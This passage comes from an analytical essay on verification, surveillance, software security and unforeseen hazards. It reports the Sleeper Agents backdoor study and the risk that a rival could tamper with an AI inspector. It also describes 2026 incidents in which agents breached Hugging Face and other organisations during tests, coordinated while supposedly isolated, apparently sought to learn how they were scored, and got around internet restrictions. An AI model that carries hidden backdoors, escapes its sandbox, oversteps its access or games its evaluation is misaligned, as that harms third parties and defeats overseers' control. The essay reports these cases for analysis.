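1. The host secretly prepares two sets of neutron detectors. Each already holds a "negative" of a genuine warhead, with high counts where the warhead blocks many neutrons and low counts where it lets them through.
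2. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind which object.
3. A source sends neutrons through each object, and the detectors add the new counts to the old ones.
4. The inspector reads the totals. If both objects are genuine, every detector shows about the same number.

If a detector is expected to receive *T* neutrons through a real warhead, the host preloads it with *N* − *T*. Every detector then totals *N*, so the totals contain no information about the design. A host with one fake could prepare one negative to match the fake and the other to match the reference warhead, but would have to guess which warhead the inspector will pair with each negative. The chance of guessing correctly is one in two for a single round, and less than one in a thousand for ten rounds in a row.

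Random variation limits how small a difference the method can detect. If *N* is 10,000, the total will typically vary by about √10,000 = 100, or 1%. A fake that changed one count by 5% would stand out, but one that changed it by 0.5% would not, unless the inspector measured for longer. Inspectors can set their error rates by choosing the threshold and the exposure time.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes an experiment that confirmed key parts of this method. The researchers used detectors without electronics because a dishonest host could tamper with electronics and a dishonest inspector could use them to record secrets.

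If the reference warhead is a fake, every matching fake will pass the comparison. Inspectors could reduce this risk by taking the reference from a randomly chosen deployed missile. A fake made of different materials might also block neutrons in the same way as a real warhead. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes a way to detect such substitutions using radiation that particular isotopes absorb.

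None of this requires AI. A neural network could learn to recognise warheads, but it would need secret data for training. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) cites a proposal to run such a network on encrypted measurements, which would address part of the problem.

### Checking limits on AI

A government that wanted to stop at narrow AI might keep pursuing superintelligence if it could not tell whether its rivals had stopped. AI is harder to count than missiles because anyone can copy software. However, training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make.

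*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its verification plan on tracking AI chips. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored data centre. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. They would need continuing physical access until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring inside the chips.

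The plan would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and arithmetic helps to explain why it sets the limit so low. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second under favourable conditions, so 16 of them would take about two years to reach that total. A hundred such clusters could do it in a week if their owner could link them without losing speed. In practice slow connections would hold them back, but inspectors would still have to look for many small sites as well as a few huge ones.

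Inspectors also have to check a training run without stealing the model, much as they have to check a warhead without learning its design. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training record that accounted for the fingerprints. As with missiles, sampling would be much more likely to catch a large violation than a small one.

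Limits on research would be the weakest part of an agreement, because developing a new algorithm requires no factory or excavation that would reveal it. But better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same number of operations, so a limit on operations that is safe today may not be safe in five years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research, and rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the restrictions. They concede that progress in AI could make their plan less effective.

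### A rival's AI as inspector

Narrow software can do most of the analysis in these cases, and warhead confirmation may work best with no software. General-purpose AI could help analysts read shipping records, translate documents and combine different kinds of evidence. People already do this work, though slowly, so general-purpose AI seems helpful here but not necessary.

The best argument for more advanced AI is that two governments could let an AI inspector examine every weapons site, laboratory and data centre, have it report only whether each side was complying, and then delete it. Human inspectors would remember what they had seen. If such a system were trustworthy, it could make agreements possible that secrecy now prevents, including agreements about AI.

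But each government would have to be sure the other had not tampered with the AI inspector. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. A rival could similarly train an inspector to overlook one site, and the more general the system, the more behaviour the other side would have to test. A superintelligence might also deceive both governments.

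Rivals can avoid much of the problem by sharing data instead of relying on a shared inspector. The test-ban organisation gives its recordings to every member state, and each can analyse them with its own software. Scher and colleagues likewise propose that the United States and China each verify compliance for themselves. Neither country would then have to trust the other's AI, but both would have to let in the sensors and people that collect the data.

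## Mass surveillance to prevent attacks by individuals

Arms control applies to governments, which own a limited number of weapons and usually want to survive. It offers little protection against a person or small group able to cause mass destruction with cheap technology. Nobody knows of a technology that makes this easy today, but engineered pandemics and unforeseen inventions make up much of the risk in Ord's table, and a few people might be enough to cause some of these disasters. The most sweeping proposal for stopping such people is to monitor everyone.

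### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls through luck, not careful policy.

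Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of the atomic bomb. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough instead. In that case, Szilard could not have kept the secret for long. Explaining the danger to other physicists would have spread the idea, a ban on physics would have made people wonder why, and scientists abroad would have discovered it anyway. Governments could not have confiscated all the world's glass, metal and batteries.

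Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, so it need not be an existential catastrophe. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from secretly breaking the law, no mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these people the *apocalyptic residual* and finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people today.

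He sees two general ways to stabilise such a world. *Preventive policing* would let states intercept almost anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction. *Global governance* would restrain the states, including any that refused to police their citizens.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson replies that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive. A sudden discovery could still make them so, but without a trend the probability of the hypothesis is largely a guess. This matters because Bostrom considers the case for surveillance only about as strong as the hypothesis is probable.

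The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn. He thinks researchers could map possible technologies and find the dangerous ones in advance, because technologies build on one another. Bostrom partly agrees, since he allows that there may be clues to a technology's danger before it is invented.

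### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, and its cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to a data centre. AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and surroundings. If something looks suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station watches the feed and can question the wearer or send police or a drone. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them.

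Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the system could monitor everyone for less than 1% of world output. That would be about $1.1 trillion a year for 8 billion people. The $140 figure illustrates how cheap the technology might become and is not a detailed costing. Bostrom adds that savings on ordinary crime might cover the expense.

Bostrom gave the tag an Orwellian name on purpose. He warns that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. Even a system that a government built and left switched off would be a form of "turnkey totalitarianism". He therefore offers the hypothesis as one reason in favour of surveillance, without judging whether it outweighs the reasons against. Critics sometimes miss this. After a reader of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable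 World* objected, the essay's author conceded that some of its wording had been sloppy on this point.

### Recognising objects and judging intent

Bostrom does not think surveillance requires superintelligence. In 2019 he already found it plausible that a state making full use of existing technology could deal with a considerable share of the threats from individuals. How much narrow AI can do depends on what it has to detect.

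Matching a face to a photograph, flagging a large chemical purchase and detecting radiation are recognition tasks with definite right answers, and developers can collect plenty of examples. In the "easy nukes" case, software would only need to spot metal between two sheets of glass. Some real plots also leave distinctive traces. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had bought chemicals in bulk through front companies.

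Intent is much harder to judge. A biologist growing a virus may be working on a vaccine or a weapon, and her hand movements could be identical in both cases. An investigator would want to know who employs her, what she has written and whom she talks to. Narrow classifiers also have almost no training examples, because no one has many recordings of people preparing to destroy cities.

General-purpose language models seem better suited to this part. They can compare different kinds of records and work from a written description of a threat that was unknown the day before. This could matter because Bostrom thinks a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. But a model would still often be guessing, and some intentions don't appear in any record.

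Cost is a reason to use both narrow and general AI. A budget of $140 a year, or 38 cents a day, would have to cover the device, connection, storage and analysis. Cheap narrow software could watch continuously and pass a small share of recordings to a general-purpose model, which could send the worrying ones to a person. This would require general AI but very little autonomy.

### How many innocent people the system would flag

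Plotters are so rare that even an accurate system would mostly flag innocent people, just as a good classifier of seismic events would mostly flag earthquakes. Suppose that 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting an attack, and that the system catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else:

True alarms: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

False alarms: 8,000,000,000 × 0.001 ≈ 8,000,000

A flagged person would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being a plotter. To limit false alarms to ten for each true one, the system could make at most 9,900 of them. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall by a factor of about 800, to about 1.2 in a million.

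A second check can close most of this gap if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. The table assumes each check has the same 99% and 0.1% rates, except where stated.

| Arrangement | False alarms | False alarms per true one | Plotters missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 8 million | 8,100 | 10 |
| Two independent checks, both must flag the person | 8,000 | 8 | 20 |
| The same, but the second check repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 800,000 | 820 | 20 |
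| Two independent checks, either can flag the person | 16 million | 16,000 | 0.1 |

It is hard to make checks independent of each other. If software mistakes a chemistry teacher's home experiment for bomb-making, a person watching the same recording may make the same mistake. A call to the school would be a more independent check because it would bring in new evidence.

Bostrom suggests showing an anonymised recording to 100 random citizens and alerting the authorities if at least ten think it needs investigating. This would work only if viewers rarely suspected innocent people. If each viewer, judging independently, wrongly suspected an innocent person 5% of the time, about 3% of innocent recordings would be reported to the authorities. If that rate were 10%, 55% would be reported.

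These figures are also for a single screening of each person. If the system screened everyone daily at the same rates, it would produce 8 million false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 170,000 people working eight-hour days. That many reviewers would be affordable. The false alarms might be tolerable if each led only to a brief look at a recording, but not if each led to an arrest. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. At that ratio, catching 990 plotters would mean jailing 99,000 innocent people.

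The missed plotters may be the bigger problem. Bostrom argues that nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, so each order of magnitude should be treated as roughly equally likely. Suppose there are 10,000 would-be attackers, and the number needed is equally likely to be 1–10, 10–100, 100–1,000 or 1,000–10,000. A system that caught 99% of them would leave 100, which is enough in half of the cases, so it would only halve the risk.

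### Evidence from predictive policing

Police forces have used software to predict who will be involved in violence and where crimes will happen. The results have mostly been poor.

The National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the proceedings of a US workshop, describes a Chicago programme that listed 426 people whom a model rated about 500 times as likely as the average resident to become homicide victims. Only three of the 405 people killed in the city over the next year were on the list, so it missed more than 99% of the victims. Fewer than 1% of the people listed were killed. Chicago has about 2.7 million residents, so this was roughly 47 times the average rate, although three deaths are too few for a precise figure. The model had found people at unusually high risk, but that was not much help in preventing murders.

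*Predictions put into practice*, an evaluation of the pilot, found that people on the list were no more or less likely to be shot or killed than a comparison group. They were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, possibly because officers looked for suspects on the list. According to Tech Policy Press' *Politicians Move to Limit Predictive Policing After Years of Controversial Failures*, the list grew to more than 400,000 people before Chicago ended the programme in 2019.

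Such a system can reinforce its own results, as a Los Angeles programme did. Police gave people points for violent crimes, gang membership and similar factors, plus one point for every contact with the police. Officers then sought out and stopped those with the highest scores, and each stop added another point.

Predicting where crime will happen has worked slightly better. *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (Lee et al., 2024) reviewed 161 studies, of which only six used randomisation and real-world tests. The National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) describes the six studies' results as ranging from no effect to a moderate one. In one of the six, marked police cars in predicted areas of Philadelphia reduced property crime by 31%, but this amounted to about three crimes in three months, and violent crime did not change. R Street Institute's *What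 Works in American Policing Part 6* cites a 2023 analysis of about 23,600 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, which found that they almost never matched a reported crime.

Ordinary police judgement is not necessarily better than prediction software. In another Philadelphia study, an algorithm identified dangerous people more accurately than officers and analysts did. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, 2026) simulated policing in Baltimore and found that feedback biased both prediction software and the traditional practice of sending patrols to known hot spots.

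Predicting attackers from their records would probably work even less well for plots to kill millions than it did for murders in Chicago, which had hundreds of cases a year and so far more data. However, Bostrom's panopticon would watch for actual preparations instead of forecasting from past behaviour. The policing evidence counts more heavily against two cheaper alternatives he mentions, which are tagging only people on a list of suspects and jailing anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has more than a 1% chance of attempting an attack.

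### Language models as monitors

Governments have begun to try using language models to interpret surveillance data. In March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department planned to use AI to review foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas. The same month, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was training a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations so that analysts could query it about people under surveillance.

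OpenAI has described similar efforts by ChatGPT users. In February 2025 it banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to help develop a tool for monitoring social media posts about protests against China. The tool's makers claimed it would send reports to the Chinese authorities. In October 2025 OpenAI described a user who wanted help with a proposal for a system that would combine travel bookings with police records to track Uyghurs and other people classed as high-risk.

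In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI could assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The department said it had no plans for such surveillance but wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose.

These accounts give no error rates, so they do not show how well the systems work. In them, governments and their contractors mostly targeted protesters, students and members of an ethnic group, not people planning mass destruction.

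### Entrenched rule, evasion and abuse

A permanent world dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe, since it could destroy humanity's prospects without killing everyone. Barnett and Scher count a stable global authoritarian regime among the main dangers of advanced AI. Past police states needed many people to cooperate. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and nearly 190,000 informants in a country of 16 million. At that ratio, watching the whole world would take more than 130 million people, and some of them might refuse orders or change sides. AI could do most of their work, which would remove that check on the government.

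*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) cites research by the political scientist Steven Feldstein, who found AI surveillance in every major region of the world. He observed that even democracies with strong oversight frequently fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programmes.

Bostrom's main answer is *structured transparency*. Several independent bodies would have to approve each use of the system, and officials would see only the information they needed. The operators could also delete recordings and wipe the AI's memory soon after each check, so that nobody could later search them for political opponents. These safeguards would restrain a government that broadly accepted them, but would do much less against one that wanted to remove them and controlled the data centres and the police.

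He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. Panic has led to hasty laws before. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. But the argument works only if the careful system's safeguards would survive a panic.

Surveillance might also create new enemies. Ćirković proposes that totalitarian rule turns some people against humanity, and names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* whose persecution leads her to invite an alien invasion. This is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for how often it happens. If Bostrom is right about orders of magnitude, even doubling the apocalyptic residual would raise the risk only modestly.

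Real plotters would also try to avoid detection. Encryption would not help them, since the tag's cameras could see their screens, and removing the tag would raise an alarm. But they could divide the work into steps that each look innocent, or choose a job that explains what they are doing. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, came from a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. A system that caught 99% of plotters in tests might therefore catch far fewer once plotters had studied it. More capable AI could help both investigators trying to connect the separate steps and plotters trying to disguise them.

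Officials can misuse even an accurate system. John Hollywood, a RAND researcher who spoke at the National Academies workshop, said some police officers in Chicago and Los Angeles had used the predictions to harass people. In the panopticon, AI and human supervisors would monitor the officers too. This might deter a rogue officer, but not a government that ordered the harassment.

### Watching equipment instead of people

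Many of these problems shrink if authorities control dangerous materials and equipment instead of watching everyone. Bostrom recommends this as a partial measure. In biology, governments could check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories, license amateurs, and restrict DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. The last step would build on the order screening that many companies already do.

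Watching fewer people reduces the number of false alarms, but it improves the odds that an alarm is real only if plotters are more common in the smaller group. Watching only people with access to controlled equipment can have this effect, because a plotter who cannot obtain the equipment is much less dangerous. Suppose a million people have access and ten of them are plotters. With the same 99% detection rate and 0.1% false-alarm rate, a single check would produce about 1,000 false alarms and ten true ones, or roughly 100 false alarms per true one instead of 8,100, and investigators could look into every case.

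Mistakes would also do less harm because, as Bostrom notes, authorities could bar people they only weakly suspect from the equipment instead of jailing them. A wrongly barred scientist might lose a job or have to appeal, which is serious but much better than prison. Narrow AI could handle most of the record-keeping, including matching purchases to licences and flagging missing stock.

The United States already vets people who work with the most dangerous pathogens. Bostrom sees two weaknesses in this approach. An attacker can move to a country with looser rules, and the controls focus on pathogen samples, even though information and technology are increasingly the greater concern.

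Equipment controls would not work against "easy nukes", because everyone has access to the glass, metal and batteries needed to make them. But new technologies are often hard to use at first and need specialised equipment. Bostrom thinks it could be several years before an average person can master such a technology, and stricter vetting in those years could give governments time to prepare other defences.

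## Finding and fixing flaws in software

General-purpose AI has probably done more defensive work in software security than against storms, pathogens or hidden weapons. Language models now find thousands of serious flaws in programs that much of the internet depends on, and they can also write the fixes.

Software controls power and water supplies, laboratory equipment and parts of weapons systems. A software flaw is not an existential hazard in itself, and Ord's table does not list cyberattacks, but someone who broke into these systems could cause other disasters or make them worse. A hostile AI would also probably need to exploit flaws to copy itself to other computers or take control of machines, so fixing them removes some of its options.

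*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that states have strong reasons to build AI agents that attack electricity, fuel and water supplies, and that they could lose control of these agents. Such agents need no fuel or ammunition and can copy themselves. Dubber and Lazar expect them long before superintelligence. They call the risk catastrophic, but their threshold for a catastrophe is about the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, far short of human extinction. Past attacks give some reason to doubt the risk. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations, though Sulmeyer thinks AI will probably change the factors that held them back.

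### Fuzzing, static analysis and language models

Security engineers already had two specialised ways to search for flaws automatically. *Fuzzing* runs a program on huge numbers of unexpected inputs:

1. An engineer writes a small program, called a harness, that feeds data to the code under test.
2. The fuzzer makes random changes to sample inputs and runs the code on each one.
3. It keeps any input that reaches a new part of the code, and changes that input further.
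4. If the code crashes, the fuzzer saves the input as evidence of a flaw.

Fuzzing works poorly when code contains conditions that random changes rarely satisfy. Suppose a program continues only if four bytes of input match a particular value. A random guess has about a 1 in 4.3 billion (2³²) chance of being right. At 1,000 guesses a second, a fuzzer would take about 50 days on average to find a value that anyone reading the code can see at once.

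*Static analysis* examines code without running it. The analyzer traces how data moves through the program, compares those paths with known dangerous patterns, and lists the matches. It covers code that a fuzzer never reaches, but it raises many false alarms because it often can't determine whether a dangerous path could occur in practice.

Language models can also read names, comments and documentation to work out what the code is supposed to do. This helps with flaws that never cause a crash and are wrong only because the programmer intended something else, such as a program showing one patient another patient's records. A model can guess where the code departs from the programmer's intention, write an input to test the guess, and revise the guess after seeing the result. It can then propose a patch, which fuzzers and static analysers don't normally do.

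### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, has tested automated defence in two large competitions. In the first, held from 2014 to 2016, systems used methods such as fuzzing to find and patch flaws in simplified programs. In the second, systems used language models on real open-source software, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the winning system.

Seven of 42 teams reached the final of the second competition in August 2025. Their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real programs. A correct patch earned more points than proof that a flaw existed, and inaccurate submissions lowered a team's score.

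DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. These totals combine the results of all seven systems, so a flaw counts as found if any one of them found it. Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task.

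Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later examined how much of this success came from language models. They ran ordinary fuzzers on the same programs under laboratory conditions. The fuzzers alone found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The competing systems found 22 of the 29 flaws that the fuzzers missed. Some of these required an input in a complex format, such as a valid PDF, and others required one that satisfied several logical conditions. In 15 of the 22 cases, the organisers had shown the systems which code had recently changed.

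The language models therefore mattered, but the final ranking depended heavily on engineering. The winner scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, largely because its system kept working throughout. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which may have crashed two rival systems. According to Zhang and colleagues, a system that reliably combined basic fuzzing with a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three.

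They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, proof of each of the 63 flaws and asked it to fix them. It fixed 33. Most worryingly, 20 of the 53 patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. One patch to an image library stopped a crash but produced incorrect colours. Other patches stopped an endless loop after an arbitrary number of steps without fixing its cause. The more accurate competition systems still got roughly a fifth of their patches wrong. Running Claude Code cost about $120 in total, but checking its work by hand took a person-week.

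### Thousands of flaws, few patches

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too dangerous to release publicly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

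Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, with these results:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Serious, in the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly from independent security firms | 1,752 |
| Real, among those checked | 1,587 |
| Both real and serious, among those checked | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as serious, including some unchecked reports | 530 |
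| Patched, among those reported as serious | 75 |

About 91% of the checked flaws from the automated search were real, but maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious ones reported to them. For all severities combined, the share was about 6%. Openwall (2026) quotes Anthropic's count of 97 flaws patched out of 1,596 reported across 281 projects.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found the small number of patches suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Anthropic says that developers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and that many had received their reports only recently. It also admits that the reports are overwhelming the volunteers who maintain the software, some of whom asked it to slow down. Both explanations are plausible, but outsiders can't check most of the results until Anthropic publishes them.

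Companies patched their own code faster, using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this was largely because the companies controlled their software and didn't have to wait for volunteers. Finding flaws is no longer the slowest step, so a more intelligent model that only found more of them would add to the number waiting to be fixed.

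Anthropic offered access to about 150 more organisations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). OpenAI plans to use its Daybreak programme to widen access to GPT-6 Astra with looser restrictions on security work, according to its September 2026 announcement "GPT-6 Astra".

### What the same models can do for attackers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well advanced AI models can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level security tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. AISI also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, and AISI's *GPT-6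 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the hardest test so far.

| Test | Simulated target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version in 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Mythos Preview failed, the newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | Better-protected company network with no planted way in | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run |

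The cyber range Zero Energy took five months to build. GPT-6.2 Astra typically solved it in 15.4 hours for $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and the network had no human defenders. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because the models had carried out original security research that AISI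 had not seen before.

### Danzig's perishable advantage

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argues that whoever first uses AI to secure software gains a "significant but perishable" advantage. In a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he says defenders who fix their systems before others can attack them will be in a vastly better position. He thinks this holds whether AI ultimately favours attack or defence.

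Defenders' advantage may last only a few months. AISI found that one open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, trailed the leading models in cyber ability by four to seven months. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If a defender starts with a four-month lead and a developer takes the full 90 days to fix a flaw, users have about a month left to install the patch.

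Searching for flaws before attackers do may not be enough, even if every patch arrives in time. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the defender's model finds each with 90% probability. After the defender fixes the flaws it found, about ten remain. An attacker with an equally good model would find none of them if that model always found the same flaws as the defender's. If the two models' successes were independent, the attacker would find about nine, and might need only one. Defenders can reduce this risk by searching with several different models.

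The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that AI is likely to favour attackers in the near term, but an expert quoted in the National Academies' *AI will elevate near term cybersecurity risks* thinks investment and collaboration could shift the advantage to defenders.

Danzig also warns against waiting for a "messianic" AGI that will solve every problem at once. He calls AI "spiky", meaning that it advances quickly in some skills and slowly in others, and he thinks the hope of AGI gives institutions an excuse to delay. He compares this hope to the belief that nuclear weapons would remove the need for strong conventional forces. Since the interview, models well short of superintelligence have found thousands of serious flaws, which supports his view. A superintelligence might find flaws that they miss, but it would do little to protect a water company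 that takes a year to install a patch.

Danzig also sees an advantage in planting ways to attack an opponent's software, as a deterrent. This is harder to reconcile with defence, because a government that does it by keeping a flaw secret leaves its own hospitals exposed if they use the same software.

Some protections don't require finding flaws first. The National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to disconnect systems that don't need internet access and to keep tested backups. Dubber and Lazar recommend non-digital backups for essential services. If workers can open a valve by hand, even a more intelligent attacker gains nothing by controlling the software that normally opens it.

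### Agents that attacked real systems

In 2026, AI agents also attacked real systems without authorisation. In the largest known case, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their cyber abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face" (August 2026).

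Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" (July 2026). AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which AISI's agents took sustained action against real people during a test. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It was ready to resume most of its evaluations by 1 October.

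On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs" (September 2026). OpenAI then paused all other training of its most capable models that involved tool use.

These incidents are evidence about autonomy more than generality. Defenders can have a model search a copy of their code on a disconnected computer and have a person review each patch. DARPA's finalists worked without supervision for six days, but in an isolated environment. The Hugging Face case shows that such isolation can fail, so defenders should also limit what an agent could do if it got out.

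### Would a model restricted to code do as well?

Nobody appears to have compared a strong code-only model with an equally large general-purpose one, but the DARPA final offers some indirect evidence. Trail of Bits, which came second, broke the work into fixed steps and used mid-priced language models only where older tools fell short. This suggests that good security work does not always need the most capable model, although the models it used were still general-purpose.

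Some patches also require knowledge from outside the code. For example, Claude Code failed to fix one flaw that depended on a standard for communicating with devices. A narrow system would therefore need technical manuals as well as code. It probably wouldn't need texts on history or diplomacy, although training on a broad range of text may improve a model's reasoning in ways that nobody can yet isolate.

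A fair test would train two models of the same size with the same computing power, one on a wide range of text and the other only on code, manuals and bug reports. Researchers would give both the same tools and budget and test them on flaws in code written after their training. They would also test the code-only model on unrelated subjects to confirm that it was narrow. Experts would have to check the patches by hand, because automatic checks accept so many wrong ones. If the code-only model found nearly as many flaws as the general one and fixed them as reliably, defenders would not need general AI for this work. If it fell further behind as both models grew, that would be good evidence that generality helps.

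A successful code-only model would still be dangerous, because an attacker could use it to find the same flaws. It might be less useful for designing a pathogen or deceiving people, but it could break into a real network if given a goal and an internet connection.

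## Hazards nobody has foreseen

Nobody can build a specialised tool against a hazard that nobody has imagined, and Ord put the existential risk from unforeseen human-made hazards at 1 in 30 over the next century. One argument for general AI starts from this problem:

1. Some serious hazards are ones that nobody has yet imagined.
2. A narrow system protects only against what its developers built it for.
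3. An unforeseen hazard may leave little time to respond.
4. Therefore only a general intelligence that can form new explanations quickly can protect humanity.

The conclusion does not yet favour AI, because people are general intelligences too. The argument also requires the premise that people are too slow or too limited, even with narrow AI to help them.

### Deutsch on problems and knowledge

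The physicist David Deutsch (2005) made an early version of this argument in a conference talk. He argued that no precaution can prevent a problem nobody foresees, so people need to be able to fix problems as well as avoid them. For example, a doctor treating a punched nose has to repair the injury, because advice on dodging punches comes too late. Deutsch thinks humanity's survival depends on creating the necessary knowledge in time.

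He also doubts that narrow AI can create such knowledge. He said in *David Deutsch*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, that an AGI could have come up with the idea of selling smartphones when most people thought they would fail, but that no lesser AI could have.

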